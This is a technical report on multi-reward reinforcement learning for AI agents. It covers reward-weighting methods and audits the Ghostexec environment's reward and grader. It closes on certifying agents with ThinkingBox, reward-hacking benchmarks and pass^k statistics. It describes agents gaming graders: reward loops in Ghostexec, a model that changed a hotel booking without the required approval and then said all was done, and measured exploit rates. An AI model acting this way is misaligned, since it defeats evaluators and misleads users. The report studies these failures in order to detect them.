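The training figures are averages over the whole run, and the maximum rises with the number of rewards, so the figures can be compared only within a row. With four rewards, GDPO's training reward was 13% higher than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. WAS-PO had the highest training reward and the lowest accuracy. The accuracy figures in that row come from only two runs per method, and all the experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. WAS-PO also replaces GDPO's normalisation within each task with normalisation across the batch, so the correction for correlation may not explain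 all of the differences.

Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend their method for improving accuracy on new prompts. They advise a simpler step, merging rewards that measure nearly the same thing. In the calendar environment, that would mean removing solved clashes from the task count.

### Weights that change during training

Several groups have tried to adjust the weights automatically as the agent learns. They have similar complaints about fixed weights, but their rules can change the weights in completely different ways.

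SAW, a method from He and colleagues, sets each weight in proportion to the score's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. A score that has become high and uniform gets less weight. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose SA-MRPO in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*. It multiplies each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average score as a fraction of its possible range and γ controls how strongly the weights respond to s. This also reduces the weight on skills the agent has nearly mastered.

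Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, focus on how often a reward varies within a group. GDPO gives each reward the same influence in every group where it varies, so a reward that varies in more groups has more influence on the whole batch. Their method, DARA, finds the reward that varies most often and multiplies every other reward's advantages by

√(highest share of groups that vary / this reward's share)

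up to a limit. A reward that rarely differs between attempts therefore gets more weight when it does.

Consider an agent that keeps relationships intact in 95% of episodes and resolves conflicts in 50%. With four attempts per task and the same success rates on every task, the conflict reward varies in 87.5% of groups and the relationship reward in 18.5%. Before any limit, and with γ = 1, the methods change the weight on relationships relative to conflicts as follows:

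| Method | Weight on relationships relative to conflicts |
|---|---|
| GDPO with equal fixed weights | 1 |
| DARA | 2.17 |
| SAW | 0.23 |
| SA-MRPO | 0.10 |

DARA puts more than 20 times as much relative weight on relationships as SA-MRPO does. Neither statistic measures how serious the remaining 5% of failures are. The agent should concentrate on conflicts if those failures are harmless lapses in tone, but on relationships if each one loses a client, even though its average there is already high.

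Changing the weights can also turn an attempt's advantage from positive to negative. Suppose an attempt has a normalised score of 1 for conflicts and −0.8 for relationships. Equal fixed weights give it an advantage of 0.2. If the agent's average is 0.9 for conflicts and 0.5 for relationships, SA-MRPO uses weights of 0.1 and 0.5, so the advantage becomes 0.1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3. Wang and colleagues derive the value of γ at which this reversal happens. They acknowledge that their method has no safeguard to preserve a skill after reducing its weight.

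The reported gains are mostly modest. SAW raised tool-calling accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points in He and colleagues' four comparisons. SA-MRPO improved accuracy over GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, by up to 5% on one test, but each setting had only one training run. DARA brought the format reward to 0.8 in 14 or 15 training steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. By step 100, DARA's accuracy was at most 0.8 points higher than GDPO's, and one version of DARA was slightly less accurate than GDPO with the larger model.

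DARA's clearest advantage came when Zheng and colleagues added a third reward, for keeping the model's reasoning to 16 words. With GDPO, correct formatting in multi-turn conversations fell from 91.4% to 83.2%, although the format reward had not changed. Average correct formatting across all test types fell by 2.7 points with GDPO and by 0.1 to 1.0 points with the two versions of DARA. Adding a reward can thus weaken the effect of an existing one, even if the existing reward's stated weight stays the same.

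Lu and colleagues tested a method that leaves the chosen weights unchanged but multiplies the whole reward when the model reaches a new best combination of accuracy, brevity and clarity. It improved all three averages in four of nine comparisons with fixed weights alone. The multiplier is the same for every attempt in a training step, so it would cancel in any version of GRPO that divides by the group's standard deviation. If their version does, the differences in their three GRPO comparisons are just variation between runs. Their other method changes the weights using each objective's effect on the model's gradients. It gave better combinations than fixed weights in their main mathematics experiment.

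### Gates and minimum scores

A gate turns a preference into a requirement by withholding some or all of the reward until a score reaches a minimum. Changing the weights does not do this. Liu and colleagues' conditional length reward is one such gate. OpenEnv's `Sequential` component applies checks in order and returns zero as soon as one returns zero, so a program that does not compile gets no reward for style. This also saves money if the later checks use a language model.

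A gate can apply to only part of the reward. Ye and colleagues reward their image-captioning model for its language only if the caption's length is within a set range relative to a reference caption. They preferred this to a penalty that grows steadily with the difference in length, because that could push the model towards the reference length too early and limit what it tried.

If an agent has never scored above 0.3 for relationships, a gate that withholds the whole reward until that score reaches 0.4 returns zero every time, and GRPO has nothing to learn from. A developer could start with a lower threshold, or gate only the rewards that the agent might otherwise earn at the expense of relationships. A gate also gives the agent no reason to improve a score beyond the threshold, unless that score is also rewarded separately.

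Using the minimum score as the reward needs no threshold and always directs training towards the weakest dimension, but it ignores improvement in the others. An agent that moves from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.9) gets no extra reward. Zheng and colleagues list RVPO, a method that uses a smoothed minimum to emphasise low scores without ignoring the rest. Any minimum also requires scores on comparable scales, since 0.4 for conflicts and 0.4 for relationships may represent very different levels of quality.

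Developers can also apply minimum scores when selecting training data. Ding used AdaRubric's minimum for each criterion, among other filters, to choose pairs of better and worse attempts, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on them with Direct Preference Optimization. These are the success rates on WebArena:

| Filter | Data kept | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 21.7% |
| Minimum overall score | 72.3% | 24.0% |
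| Minimum score on every criterion | 61.5% | 27.8% |
| All filters combined | 47.2% | 26.9% |

Checking each criterion gave a better agent than checking only the average, even though it left less data. The table has only one result per filter, so the gap between the last two is probably too small to interpret.

Ding also claims to prove that no overall threshold can rule out a hidden weakness, but the proof doesn't account for scores being capped at 5. In the earlier example with scores of 5, 5 and 1, the weak criterion has a weight of 0.3. An overall pass mark of 4.4 would reject every attempt that scores below 3 on that criterion, because even perfect scores elsewhere could not make up for it. The impossibility claim is therefore too strong, but a separate minimum is still the better tool, because a pass mark of 4.4 would also reject an attempt that scores 4 on everything.

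### The case for fixed weights

A fixed weighted sum is easy to inspect. Anyone with the component scores and weights can recompute the reward, see which score changed it, and argue about whether the weights are right. With SAW or DARA, an attempt's advantage also depends on the rest of the batch, so a developer needs the batch statistics as well to reconstruct what the agent learned.

Fixed weights also give training a stable target. If all the weights are positive, a policy with the highest weighted sum of scores is always on the Pareto front, because any policy that did better on one score and no worse on the others would have a higher sum. Fixed weights fit well with potential-based shaping too, because a fixed weighted sum of potentials is a potential.

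With automatic methods, someone still has to choose γ, DARA's limit or the possible range of each score, and these settings are harder to explain to a user than a fixed weight for each kind of progress. The small and inconsistent gains so far are not a strong reason to give up a simple reward that works.

Fixed weights make sense when a user would accept the trade they imply, such as a slightly slower answer for a slightly better one. They are a poor way to express a requirement, such as keeping a client's trust. A requirement needs a gate or a minimum in the reward and the same condition in the final grader. Before training, a developer can run the untrained agent on a sample of tasks and measure how much each score varies and how the scores correlate. OpenEnv's rubrics keep the latest score for each component, so the training program can log the scores separately and the developer can see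 the relationship score fall even while the total rises.

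## How do the two scores behave in one public training environment?

*Ghostexec* publishes the code for its step reward and its trajectory-level graders, so anyone can compute both scores for the same episode. As a small hackathon entry, it can illustrate how the two scores interact, but it is not evidence about how leading laboratories train or test their agents.

The agent acts as chief of staff to an executive. The easy scenario opens at 8:00 on a Tuesday with 30 emails, ten meetings and 12 tasks. Four pairs of meetings clash, five critical emails need a reply, and 11 of the tasks are unfinished. At each step, the agent reads a text briefing and chooses one of eight actions, such as replying to an email, moving or cancelling a meeting, or completing a task. An episode lasts up to 20 steps.

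### What each step earns

The program first combines three scores for what changed during the step:

base = 0.35 × conflict + 0.35 × relationship + 0.30 × task

It then adds shaping terms and multiplies the total by 0.48. An invalid action lowers the reward by a further 0.25, and doing nothing lowers it by 0.15. At the end of the episode, the agent gains 10 if the executive's stress is below 40 out of 100. It loses 15 if an important contact is furious or more than three critical emails are still unanswered.

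These are the resulting exchange rates between the three scores, before any shaping:

| Event | Score | After weighting | After scaling by 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An important contact's mood improves | 3 | 1.05 | 0.504 |
| An important contact's mood worsens | −4 | −1.40 | −0.672 |
| The agent moves a meeting to remove a clash, and everyone involved is calm | 3.22 | 1.127 | 0.541 |
| The same move, but someone involved is upset | 2.22 | 0.777 | 0.373 |
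| The agent finishes a task on time | 2.06 | 0.618 | 0.297 |
| A task becomes overdue | −2 | −0.60 | −0.288 |

One improved mood is therefore worth 1.7 tasks finished on time, although the ratio of the weights is 1.17. Three tasks finished on time make up for one worsened mood.

The relationship score depends on the direction of a mood change but not its size. Moods run from furious through angry, annoyed and neutral to happy. An agent earns 3 points if an important contact goes from angry to happy in one step, but 9 if the change takes three steps. It loses 4 points if the contact falls from happy to angry in one step. An agent that could repeatedly cheer the contact up in three steps and then upset them in one would gain 5 points each time, so the score relies on the simulation not allowing this.

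The next table gives the full reward for some actions in the easy scenario, assuming the action comes mid-episode, moods and stress do not change during the step, and no task is overdue.

| Action | Base | Shaping | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the client demo, which clashes with the board call, to 18:00 | 0.777 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Cancel the client demo | 0.742 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Complete the expense report on time | 0.618 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
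| Reply to an angry board member's critical email | 0.287 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Move a coffee meeting from one free slot to another | 0.035 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Archive a newsletter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Try to move a meeting into an occupied slot | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

Cancelling the demo earns almost as much as moving it, even though the client is already angry. Only the relationship score discourages cancelling, and only if the simulation lowers the client's mood when the agent cancels. A developer who wanted the demo to take place would need to check directly that it does.

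### A profitable loop that the environment blocks

The conflict score contains a possible loop. Creating a clash subtracts 3, but any valid move adds 0.10, so the net loss is 2.90. Moving the meeting away again adds 3.22 if everyone involved is calm. Together, the two moves gain 0.32 conflict units and leave the calendar as it was.

The reward code alone would allow this, but the environment does not. In a test from modelbuilderhq, the account that published the entry, the agent tries to move a coffee meeting to 9:30, when the board call and the client demo are already on the calendar. The environment rejects the move as an overlap. None of the other seven actions adds a meeting, lengthens one or restores a cancelled one, so the agent cannot create the clash.

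Clashes could still come from the scenario, because optional events can change the situation during an episode. If such an event created a clash, the agent would lose 3 and could then earn up to 3.22 by fixing it. The agent can't trigger the event whenever it likes, so it can't repeat the gain at will.

A smaller loop does seem possible. In the same set of tests, the environment accepts moving the coffee meeting to a free evening slot. The agent could presumably keep moving it between free slots, earning about 0.04 each time while other clashes remain. Twenty such moves would earn about 0.7, less any penalties for tasks that become overdue, while an agent that did nothing for 20 steps would lose 3. An agent that spent the whole episode doing either would also lose 15 at the end, because all five critical emails would still be unanswered.

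### What clipping does to the shaping

One of the shaping terms starts from a potential:

Φ = −(1.15 × unanswered critical emails + 0.90 × clashes + 0.55 × overdue tasks + 0.02 × stress)

The program limits the change in the potential Φ at each step to between −0.25 and 0.25 before adding it. Without this limit, the changes would normally cancel over any sequence that returns to the same state. Suppose two tasks become overdue during one step and the agent finishes them later, one at a time. The potential falls by 1.10, which counts as −0.25. It then rises by 0.55 twice, and each rise counts as 0.25. The potential is back where it started, but the agent has gained 0.25 from the changes.

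In this example the agent still loses points overall, because the task score subtracts 2 for each missed deadline and the clipped term adds back only 0.56 for finishing late.

A second limit caps the total of all the shaping terms at 1.25 × (|base| + 0.05) in either direction. If stress falls by 10 during a step with a base of 0.5, the potential's rise of 0.20 can count in full. If stress then rises by 10 while the agent archives a newsletter, the base is 0, so the potential's fall of 0.20 counts as only 0.0625. The agent keeps a gain of about 0.14 although stress has not changed overall. According to a comment in the code, this limit is meant to avoid exploit loops, but it stops the potential's rises and falls from cancelling out, which would have prevented loops through the potential.

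Removing both limits would not fully restore the shaping guarantee. The program never sets the potential to zero at the end of an episode, so the agent would still get extra reward for finishing with few clashes and little stress. The developers probably want that. The other shaping terms are not based on a potential. They include bonuses for particular kinds of action, for improving two scores in the same step, and for any step whose base is at least 0.35. *Ghostexec* describes its shaping only as "bounded" and does not claim that it preserves the best policy.

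### How the grader turns rewards into a grade

The trajectory-level grader takes the list of step rewards and calculates

grade = mean step reward − penalties + bonuses

It then keeps the result between 0.01 and 0.99. The penalties and bonuses depend on how many steps fall into each range. On the easy task, they are:

| Step reward | Label in the code | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | Unsafe miss | −0.12 each, up to 0.35 in total |
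| Above 0.05, up to 0.20 | Bad call | −0.03 each, up to 0.15 |
| Above 0.20, below 0.50 | Weak | −0.015 each, up to 0.06 |
| 0.50 to below 0.80 | Workable | None |
| 0.80 to below 0.95 | Strong | +0.05 if at least 80% of steps are strong or expert |
| 0.95 or more | Expert | A further +0.01 if at least 60% of steps are expert |

The medium and hard tasks use the same ranges with slightly different amounts. The penalty for an unsafe miss is 0.09 on the medium task and 0.07 on the hard one, so an agent can make more of them on the hard task before reaching the limit of 0.35.

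The labels depend only on the reward, although they sound like judgements of the agent's conduct. Archiving a newsletter earns 0 and is therefore labelled an "unsafe miss", while cancelling the angry client's demo can earn 0.61 and be labelled "workable".

The grader does measure something that the mean does not. Suppose an agent answers two critical emails, which avoids the loss of 15 at the end, and spends the other 18 steps moving the coffee meeting. If moods and stress stayed the same and no task became overdue, its return would be about 1.3. But 18 of its steps would be unsafe misses, so its grade would be the minimum, 0.01. The penalties can therefore expose an agent that collects tiny rewards for trivial actions, but not one that collects large rewards for the wrong actions.

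### An error that reaches both scores

The reward code contains an error that the grader can't correct. When the agent replies to an annoyed or angry board member, the program subtracts 0.35 from the relationship score if the tone is casual. It detects a casual tone by searching for strings such as "hey", "lol" and "cheers". The word "they" contains "hey", so a serious reply such as "I will confirm they are correct before noon" counts as casual. Including "sorry" or "best regards" avoids the penalty, because the program looks for those first.

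For the critical email in the easy scenario, this mistake cuts the reward from 0.34 to 0.21. Part of the loss comes from the relationship penalty, and the rest comes from the limit on shaping, which gets tighter when the base is lower. Training would discourage a good reply, and the grader would then include the same faulty reward in its average.

The grader would also not detect rewards that came from different episodes. *Ghostexec* recommends a WebSocket connection, which stays open between messages, for episodes of more than one step. But the entry's baseline script sends each action as a separate web request, and the server's documentation warns that separate requests may each use a new copy of the environment. If that happens, the script collects rewards from unrelated first steps and passes them to the grader as one trajectory.

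An empty list of rewards gets a grade of 0.5. This default is presumably there to keep the software from failing, but it means a missing record can score higher than a real episode.

### What the grade means on its own scale

The baseline script counts a grade of 0.60 or more as success. The easy scenario contains 20 obvious jobs (four clashes, five critical emails and 11 unfinished tasks), so we can estimate what an agent would score by doing all of them in 20 steps. The estimate assumes that every task counts as on time and that moods and stress stay at their starting levels.

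The four moves would earn about 2.7, the five replies 1.6 and the 11 tasks 3.9, for a total of 8.2 and a mean of 0.41 per step. Sixteen steps would count as weak, which would bring the maximum penalty of 0.06 and lower the grade to about 0.35. The agent would fail with a lower grade than an empty record gets, even though it finished everything on the list.

In a real episode, good replies might raise the grade by improving people's moods and reducing stress. If stress ended below 40, the final bonus of 10 would add 0.5 to the mean and bring the grade to about 0.85. The jobs alone are not enough for this agent to pass, so its result depends mainly on moods and stress.

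### How the grader can reverse the ranking

The grade depends entirely on the step rewards, but it can still rank two episodes in the opposite order from their returns. These are two episodes of 20 steps on the easy task:

| | Episode A | Episode B |
|---|---|---|
| Step rewards | Nineteen of 0 and one of 10 | Twenty of 0.3 |
| Return | 10 | 6 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Penalties | 0.35 for unsafe misses | 0.06 for weak steps |
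| Grade | 0.15 | 0.24 |

GRPO applied to the returns would reinforce episode A and discourage episode B, but the grader gives B the higher grade. An episode's grade falls as its number of low-reward steps rises, while its return does not depend on how the reward is spread across steps.

Episode A is simpler than a real run would be. In the easy scenario, an agent has to answer at least two of the five critical emails to avoid losing 15 at the end, and those replies earn some reward. If two of the zeros become 0.34, the return rises to 10.68 and the grade stays at 0.15.

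The two scores can also rank episodes of different lengths in opposite orders. An episode of five steps, each with a reward of 0.6, has a return of 3 and a grade of 0.6. That grade is well above episode B's, although episode B has twice the return.

It isn't obvious which score is right about episodes A and B. A ends with low stress, which might mean that the agent did the few things that mattered. B makes steady progress as the reward measures it, but the executive may still be under severe stress at the end. To settle the question, someone would have to check the final inbox and calendar, which neither formula captures in any detail.

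### The reported training result

The entry's training program first fine-tunes a model on example actions and then applies GRPO. *Ghostexec* reports that the mean step reward rose from 0.145 for the baseline to 0.257 after training, an increase of 77%. The same table lists the grader score and the rate of invalid actions as "not logged" for both agents. It does not give the number of training runs or the variation between episodes.

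The agent probably learned to choose actions that earn more reward. But the GRPO stage uses additional local reward functions, so this gain does not come from training on the published step reward alone.

The higher mean is not enough to calculate the missing grade. On the easy task, twenty steps of 0.257 would get a grade of 0.20. Fourteen steps of 0 and six of 0.857 have the same mean, but the penalties would lower the grade to 0.01. Twenty steps at the baseline mean of 0.145 would also get 0.01, so the grade may not have changed even though the mean improved.

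No episode with a mean of 0.257 could reach the success mark of 0.60. With a mean this low, the trained agent probably rarely earned the final bonus without large losses elsewhere, because the bonus alone adds 0.5 to the mean of a 20-step episode. Both inferences assume that the reported means cover complete episodes, which the entry does not state.

The training program could easily have logged the grade, since the grader needs only the rewards the program already had. The grade would have shown whether the improvement was spread over many steps, but not whether the executive's day went any better.

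### What an independent grader would check

An independent grader would ignore the step rewards and examine the simulation's final state and the log of actions. The easy scenario already contains enough detail to check several conditions that the reward does not cover.

For the calendar, the grader could require that no meetings overlap and that the board call and client demo both still take place. It should also account for commitments that appear only in emails. The executive has a dinner reservation at 19:00 that is not on the calendar, so moving the client demo to 19:00 would earn the same 0.62 as moving it to 18:00. Another message asks the executive to collect the children at 16:00, during a meeting from 15:30 to 16:30, and the conflict score does not count that clash either.

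For emails, the grader would need to read the replies. In one of the published tests, replying "On it." is enough to mark an email as answered. The board member asks for revised figures before noon, so a useful check would look for the figures, or at least a specific commitment to send them. A language model could judge that, and a program could check simpler rules, such as whether any message revealed the board papers under embargo until 17:00.

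A task's status is not enough evidence that the work was done. The agent can mark the expense report as done with a single `complete_task` call, without writing or submitting a report. For "Send Q3 deck to Marcus", a grader could at least check the log to see whether the agent sent the slides before marking the task as complete. Where the simulation has no action for doing the work, as with the expense report, no grader can verify it. The developers would have to add such an action or leave the task out of the grade.

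The existing interface can support these checks. The grader receives a dictionary that describes the trajectory and currently needs to contain only the rewards. The developers could add the starting state, the final state and the action log to this dictionary, and keep the mean step reward as a separate diagnostic.

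## What does it take to certify an agent trained on rewards?

A developer who builds an independent grader for *Ghostexec* will probably want to train on it too, since it scores every episode. The same score would then be both the agent's training target and the evidence that the agent works. Whether that evidence is good enough depends on what the certificate claims.

### One check for training and testing

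Microsoft's ThinkingBox uses the same check for training and certification. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of office work and a benchmark of 507 tasks. The agent works for a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk or a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. Someone asks for a change, such as a refund or access to an application, and the agent must follow a written policy while it looks up and edits records.

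Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the databases. As in τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer or employee. It always opens with the same request and reveals further facts only if the agent asks for them. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final records with the expected ones. The verdict V is a product of checks, each equal to 1 or 0:

V = c_1 × c_2 × … × c_m

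An attempt therefore fails if a single value is wrong or a single change is missing or extra. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the final message for one requirement, such as not revealing confidential information about a hotel. In the other 477 tasks, what the agent tells the user doesn't affect the verdict.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* shows why the program reads the records. A travel agent told a customer that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the field in the booking stayed empty. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and found that many looked like successes from the outside. In 67% of them, the agent changed at least one record, got no error from its last tool call and ended the conversation normally. A grader that relied on those signs, and also accepted every real success, would have reported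 a success rate of 78.5% instead of 34.4%.

Li and colleagues trained the model with V as the only reward, given at the end of the episode. They applied GRPO to Qwen3.8-27B on 187 tasks outside the benchmark. To choose these tasks, they ran the untrained model on a larger pool and kept the ones it seemed to pass between 8% and 90% of the time, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical results. After 50 updates, they ran the trained model 20 times on each benchmark task.

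Average success rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and the number of tasks that the model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. The gain in average success ranged from 3.9 points on the retail tasks to 14.5 points on the bank's IT tasks. Li and colleagues also trained two other models with a method that takes fewer computing resources because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. Average success rose from 32.9% to 53.2% for one and from 5.7% to 13.3% for the other, so the main result is unlikely to be due to chance in a single training run.

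In an example from Microsoft's post *ThinkingBox* (2026), a traveller wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which the policy allows only after a manager approves it. The untrained model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, then told the traveller everything was done. The trained model left the booking and the payments alone in all 20. According to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the work, every expected record was correct in 19 of those attempts.

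The same summary reports that the number of tasks the model passed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446. Microsoft's researchers suggest that training made the model favor approaches that already worked and use some rarer ones less. The fall is too small to be sure, because a model with a 5% chance of passing a task has only a 64% chance of passing it at least once in 20 attempts, so a few such tasks will drop out of the count by chance.

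The description of the training run lists update 50 as the best checkpoint but does not specify which tasks the researchers used to compare checkpoints. If they used the benchmark, the benchmark scores are somewhat too favourable.

### What new tasks control for

The benchmark tasks were not in the training set, so the agent could not have passed them by memorising their answers. OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified that models can reproduce solutions to tasks they have already seen.

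If the training check and the test both miss the same bad behaviour, testing the agent on new tasks will not expose it. Suppose the calendar agent learns in training that opening the board member's private diary helps it choose a free time, and the check never penalises this. It will open the diary again for a new set of meetings and pass again. Surge AI, which supplies training data, argues more generally that test tasks from the training environment cannot reveal an exploit, because they share whatever features of the environment the agent has learned to exploit.

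ThinkingBox has a blind spot of this kind in the 477 tasks where the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's messages. An agent could correctly refuse a refund in the database, tell the customer that the money was on its way, and still pass. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit. There is no sign that training made the model less honest, and the reward did not encourage dishonesty, but the test would not have detected such a change.

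GPT-5 Chat played the user in training and GPT-5.4-mini did in the test, so a trick that worked only on GPT-5 Chat would not have helped the agent there. Neither model resembles a real customer who misremembers an order number or changes their mind.

How well the result applies to other work also depends on how new the benchmark tasks were. PyTorchKR notes that Microsoft's blog post described the benchmark as outside the training distribution, while the instructions published with the code described new tasks from the same kinds of workflow and disclaimed any wider transfer. The narrower description is safer because the 187 training tasks are not public, so outsiders cannot measure their overlap with the benchmark. The evidence supports the claim that the model became more reliable at new requests of a familiar kind. A company with different policies and databases would need to test the model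 on its own tasks.

Other developers also use one simulated workplace for both training and testing. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes one based on customer support at a company that sells PC components. Even a check that looks completely objective carries the same risk. A model that turns questions into database queries can write a wrong query that happens to return the right rows from one particular database. A check that compares only the rows would reward this query in training and accept it in the test. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* describes training on examples that experts had verified, which guards against wrong answer keys. But to catch a query that is right only by chance, a tester would also have to run it on a second database with different contents.

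An agent trained on step rewards may be easier to certify in one respect. If the developer wrote the step rewards separately from the end-state check, the check is a new measurement that the agent has not been trained to pass. *Ghostexec* lacks this separation because its grader is a formula over the training rewards.

A developer who has already trained on the end-state check can recover some independence by adding a second check that was not used in training. People could read a random sample of the attempts that passed, or a program could search the tool logs for forbidden actions. The developer would have to keep the results out of later training decisions, or the second check would gradually become another training target.

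### How often agents exploit graders

Shared blind spots matter more the more often agents exploit them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek exploited weaknesses in an evaluation when an honest solution was available. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training with R1-Zero, had a rate of only 0.6%. Its developers relied mainly on worked examples in later training, whereas R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The comparison fits the worry that reinforcement learning trains models to optimize for the grader. But it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause, because all of the later training differed between the two models.

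The exploit rate depends on the tasks as well as the model. It averaged 8.1% on a chain of five realistic tasks, but 2.3% on a chain of five small, simple ones. Thaman also tightened the environment, which cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without reducing task success. These figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. A developer can therefore prevent much of the exploitation before testing begins, though even 0.8% is large when certifying a failure rate below 1%.

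A newer benchmark, *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), found much higher rates. It gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut that raised the public score but did not work on a hidden test. Language-model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. An explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

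Neither benchmark gives the exploit rate to expect in ordinary work. Prasad and colleagues planted a tempting shortcut in every task, and the two studies define an exploit differently. Newer models have also replaced most of those the studies tested. But the studies show that a developer can't assume the rate is close to zero, or make it so by adding an instruction.

The hidden test in BAITBENCH is also a good model for certification. On the tasks scored by accuracy, the typical run that the judges classified as reward hacking scored 25 percentage points lower on the hidden test than on the public one. For the other runs, the typical gap was half a point. The judges could see the hidden scores, so this does not independently confirm their verdicts. Still, the hidden test revealed the inflated scores because the shortcut no longer worked there. A new set of tasks with the same shortcut would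 have left the scores inflated.

### Average success and repeated success

Even with a perfect grader, an average success rate says little about whether an agent is dependable. If an agent has a probability θ of passing a task and its attempts are independent, the probability that it passes k times out of k is

pass^k = θ^k

For a benchmark, pass^k is the average of this value over all tasks. An agent with an average success rate of 50% might always pass half the tasks and never pass the rest, which gives a pass^20 of 50%. It might instead pass each task half the time, which gives a pass^20 of 0.5^20, or about one in a million.

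Real agents differ almost as sharply. These are results from ThinkingBox, with 20 attempts at each of the 507 tasks:

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed every time | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | 51.7% | 38 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 60.8% | 107 | 61 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra passed every attempt on more than three times as many tasks. Kimi-K3 would be more useful to someone who can check each result and try again, since it passed all but a few tasks at least once. GPT-6 Astra would be better for unattended work, provided its user could tell in advance which requests it handles reliably.

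Nobody knows θ exactly, so an evaluator has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. If an agent passes C of N attempts at a task, an unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only passes:

(number of ways to choose k from C) / (number of ways to choose k from N)

With 18 passes in 20 attempts and k = 5, this is 8,568 / 15,504, or 55.3%. The simpler estimate (C/N)^k gives 0.9^5, or 59.0%. It is too high on average because overestimating the pass rate raises the result more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers the result.

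The choice matters most when k equals the number of attempts. The unbiased estimate is then 1 for a task passed every time and 0 for any other, so its average is the share of tasks passed every time. The simpler estimate still gives 0.36 to a task passed 19 times out of 20. Li and colleagues chose the simpler estimate because it can distinguish between models on tasks that neither passes every time. For the untrained Qwen model, it gives a pass^20 of 10.9%, while the share of tasks passed every time is 38 of 507, or 7.5%.

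The published figure for Claude Opus 5 is 47.53%, which matches its plain count of 241 out of 507. That entry seems to use the stricter estimate, so it isn't fully comparable with the others in the same column. A certificate should use the plain count, because a customer who reads that an agent passed a task 20 times out of 20 will not expect the figure to include partial credit.

### How many attempts a claim needs

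A perfect record does not prove a failure rate of zero. If an agent fails a fraction r of its attempts, it has a probability of (1 − r)^n of passing n in a row. The usual 95% upper limit on r is the value that makes this probability equal to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

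An agent that passes 20 out of 20 attempts could therefore still fail about one time in seven. To show a failure rate below 1%, it needs 299 attempts without a failure, or 473 with only one failure. For an agent with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is closely approximated by 3 divided by the number of attempts.

The limit also applies to the evaluators' own checks. Thaman audited the exploit detector by reading 50 runs it had flagged and 50 it had not. The detector was right about 47 of the flagged runs and missed no exploits in the others. But a sample of 50 can't rule out exploits in as many as 5.8% of unflagged runs, which would nearly double the average exploit rate of about 6.5% implied by the published figures.

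These calculations assume that the developer runs the test once. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% will pass 299 attempts in a row about 5% of the time. If the developer keeps repeating this 299-attempt test, the agent is more likely than not to pass within 14 tests. The developer should therefore fix the number of attempts and the pass mark in advance and report every test, including those the agent failed.

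Picking out the successful tasks afterwards has a similar effect. The limit of 13.9% applies to a task chosen before the test, not to each of the 107 tasks that the trained Qwen model passed every time, because some of those got perfect records by luck. Out of 100 tasks with a true success rate of 90%, about 12 would pass all 20 attempts. If the limits had to hold for all 507 tasks at once with 95% confidence, a simple correction would raise the limit for a perfect record from 13.9% to 37%. Testing the 107 tasks again would give a better estimate of how reliable the model is on them.

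### More tasks or more attempts

Attempts at the same task share a request, a set of records and a policy, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Treating 20 attempts at one task as 20 separate pieces of evidence about the agent's work in general makes the result look more certain than it is. Li and colleagues separate two sources of variation. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

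(τ² + average of θ(1 − θ)/N) / M

where τ² measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks. More attempts per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

For the untrained Qwen model, Li and colleagues report a standard error of 1.56 percentage points. The other rows in this table follow from that figure and the formula:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error |
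|---|---|---|---|
| 507 | 1 | 507 | 2.2 points |
| 507 | 20 | 10,140 | 1.56 points |
| 507 | Unlimited | – | 1.5 points |
| 1,014 | 10 | 10,140 | 1.1 points |

Treating all 10,140 attempts as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. Even with the correct figure, the average gain from training is about four standard errors, so the choice of tasks is very unlikely to explain it.

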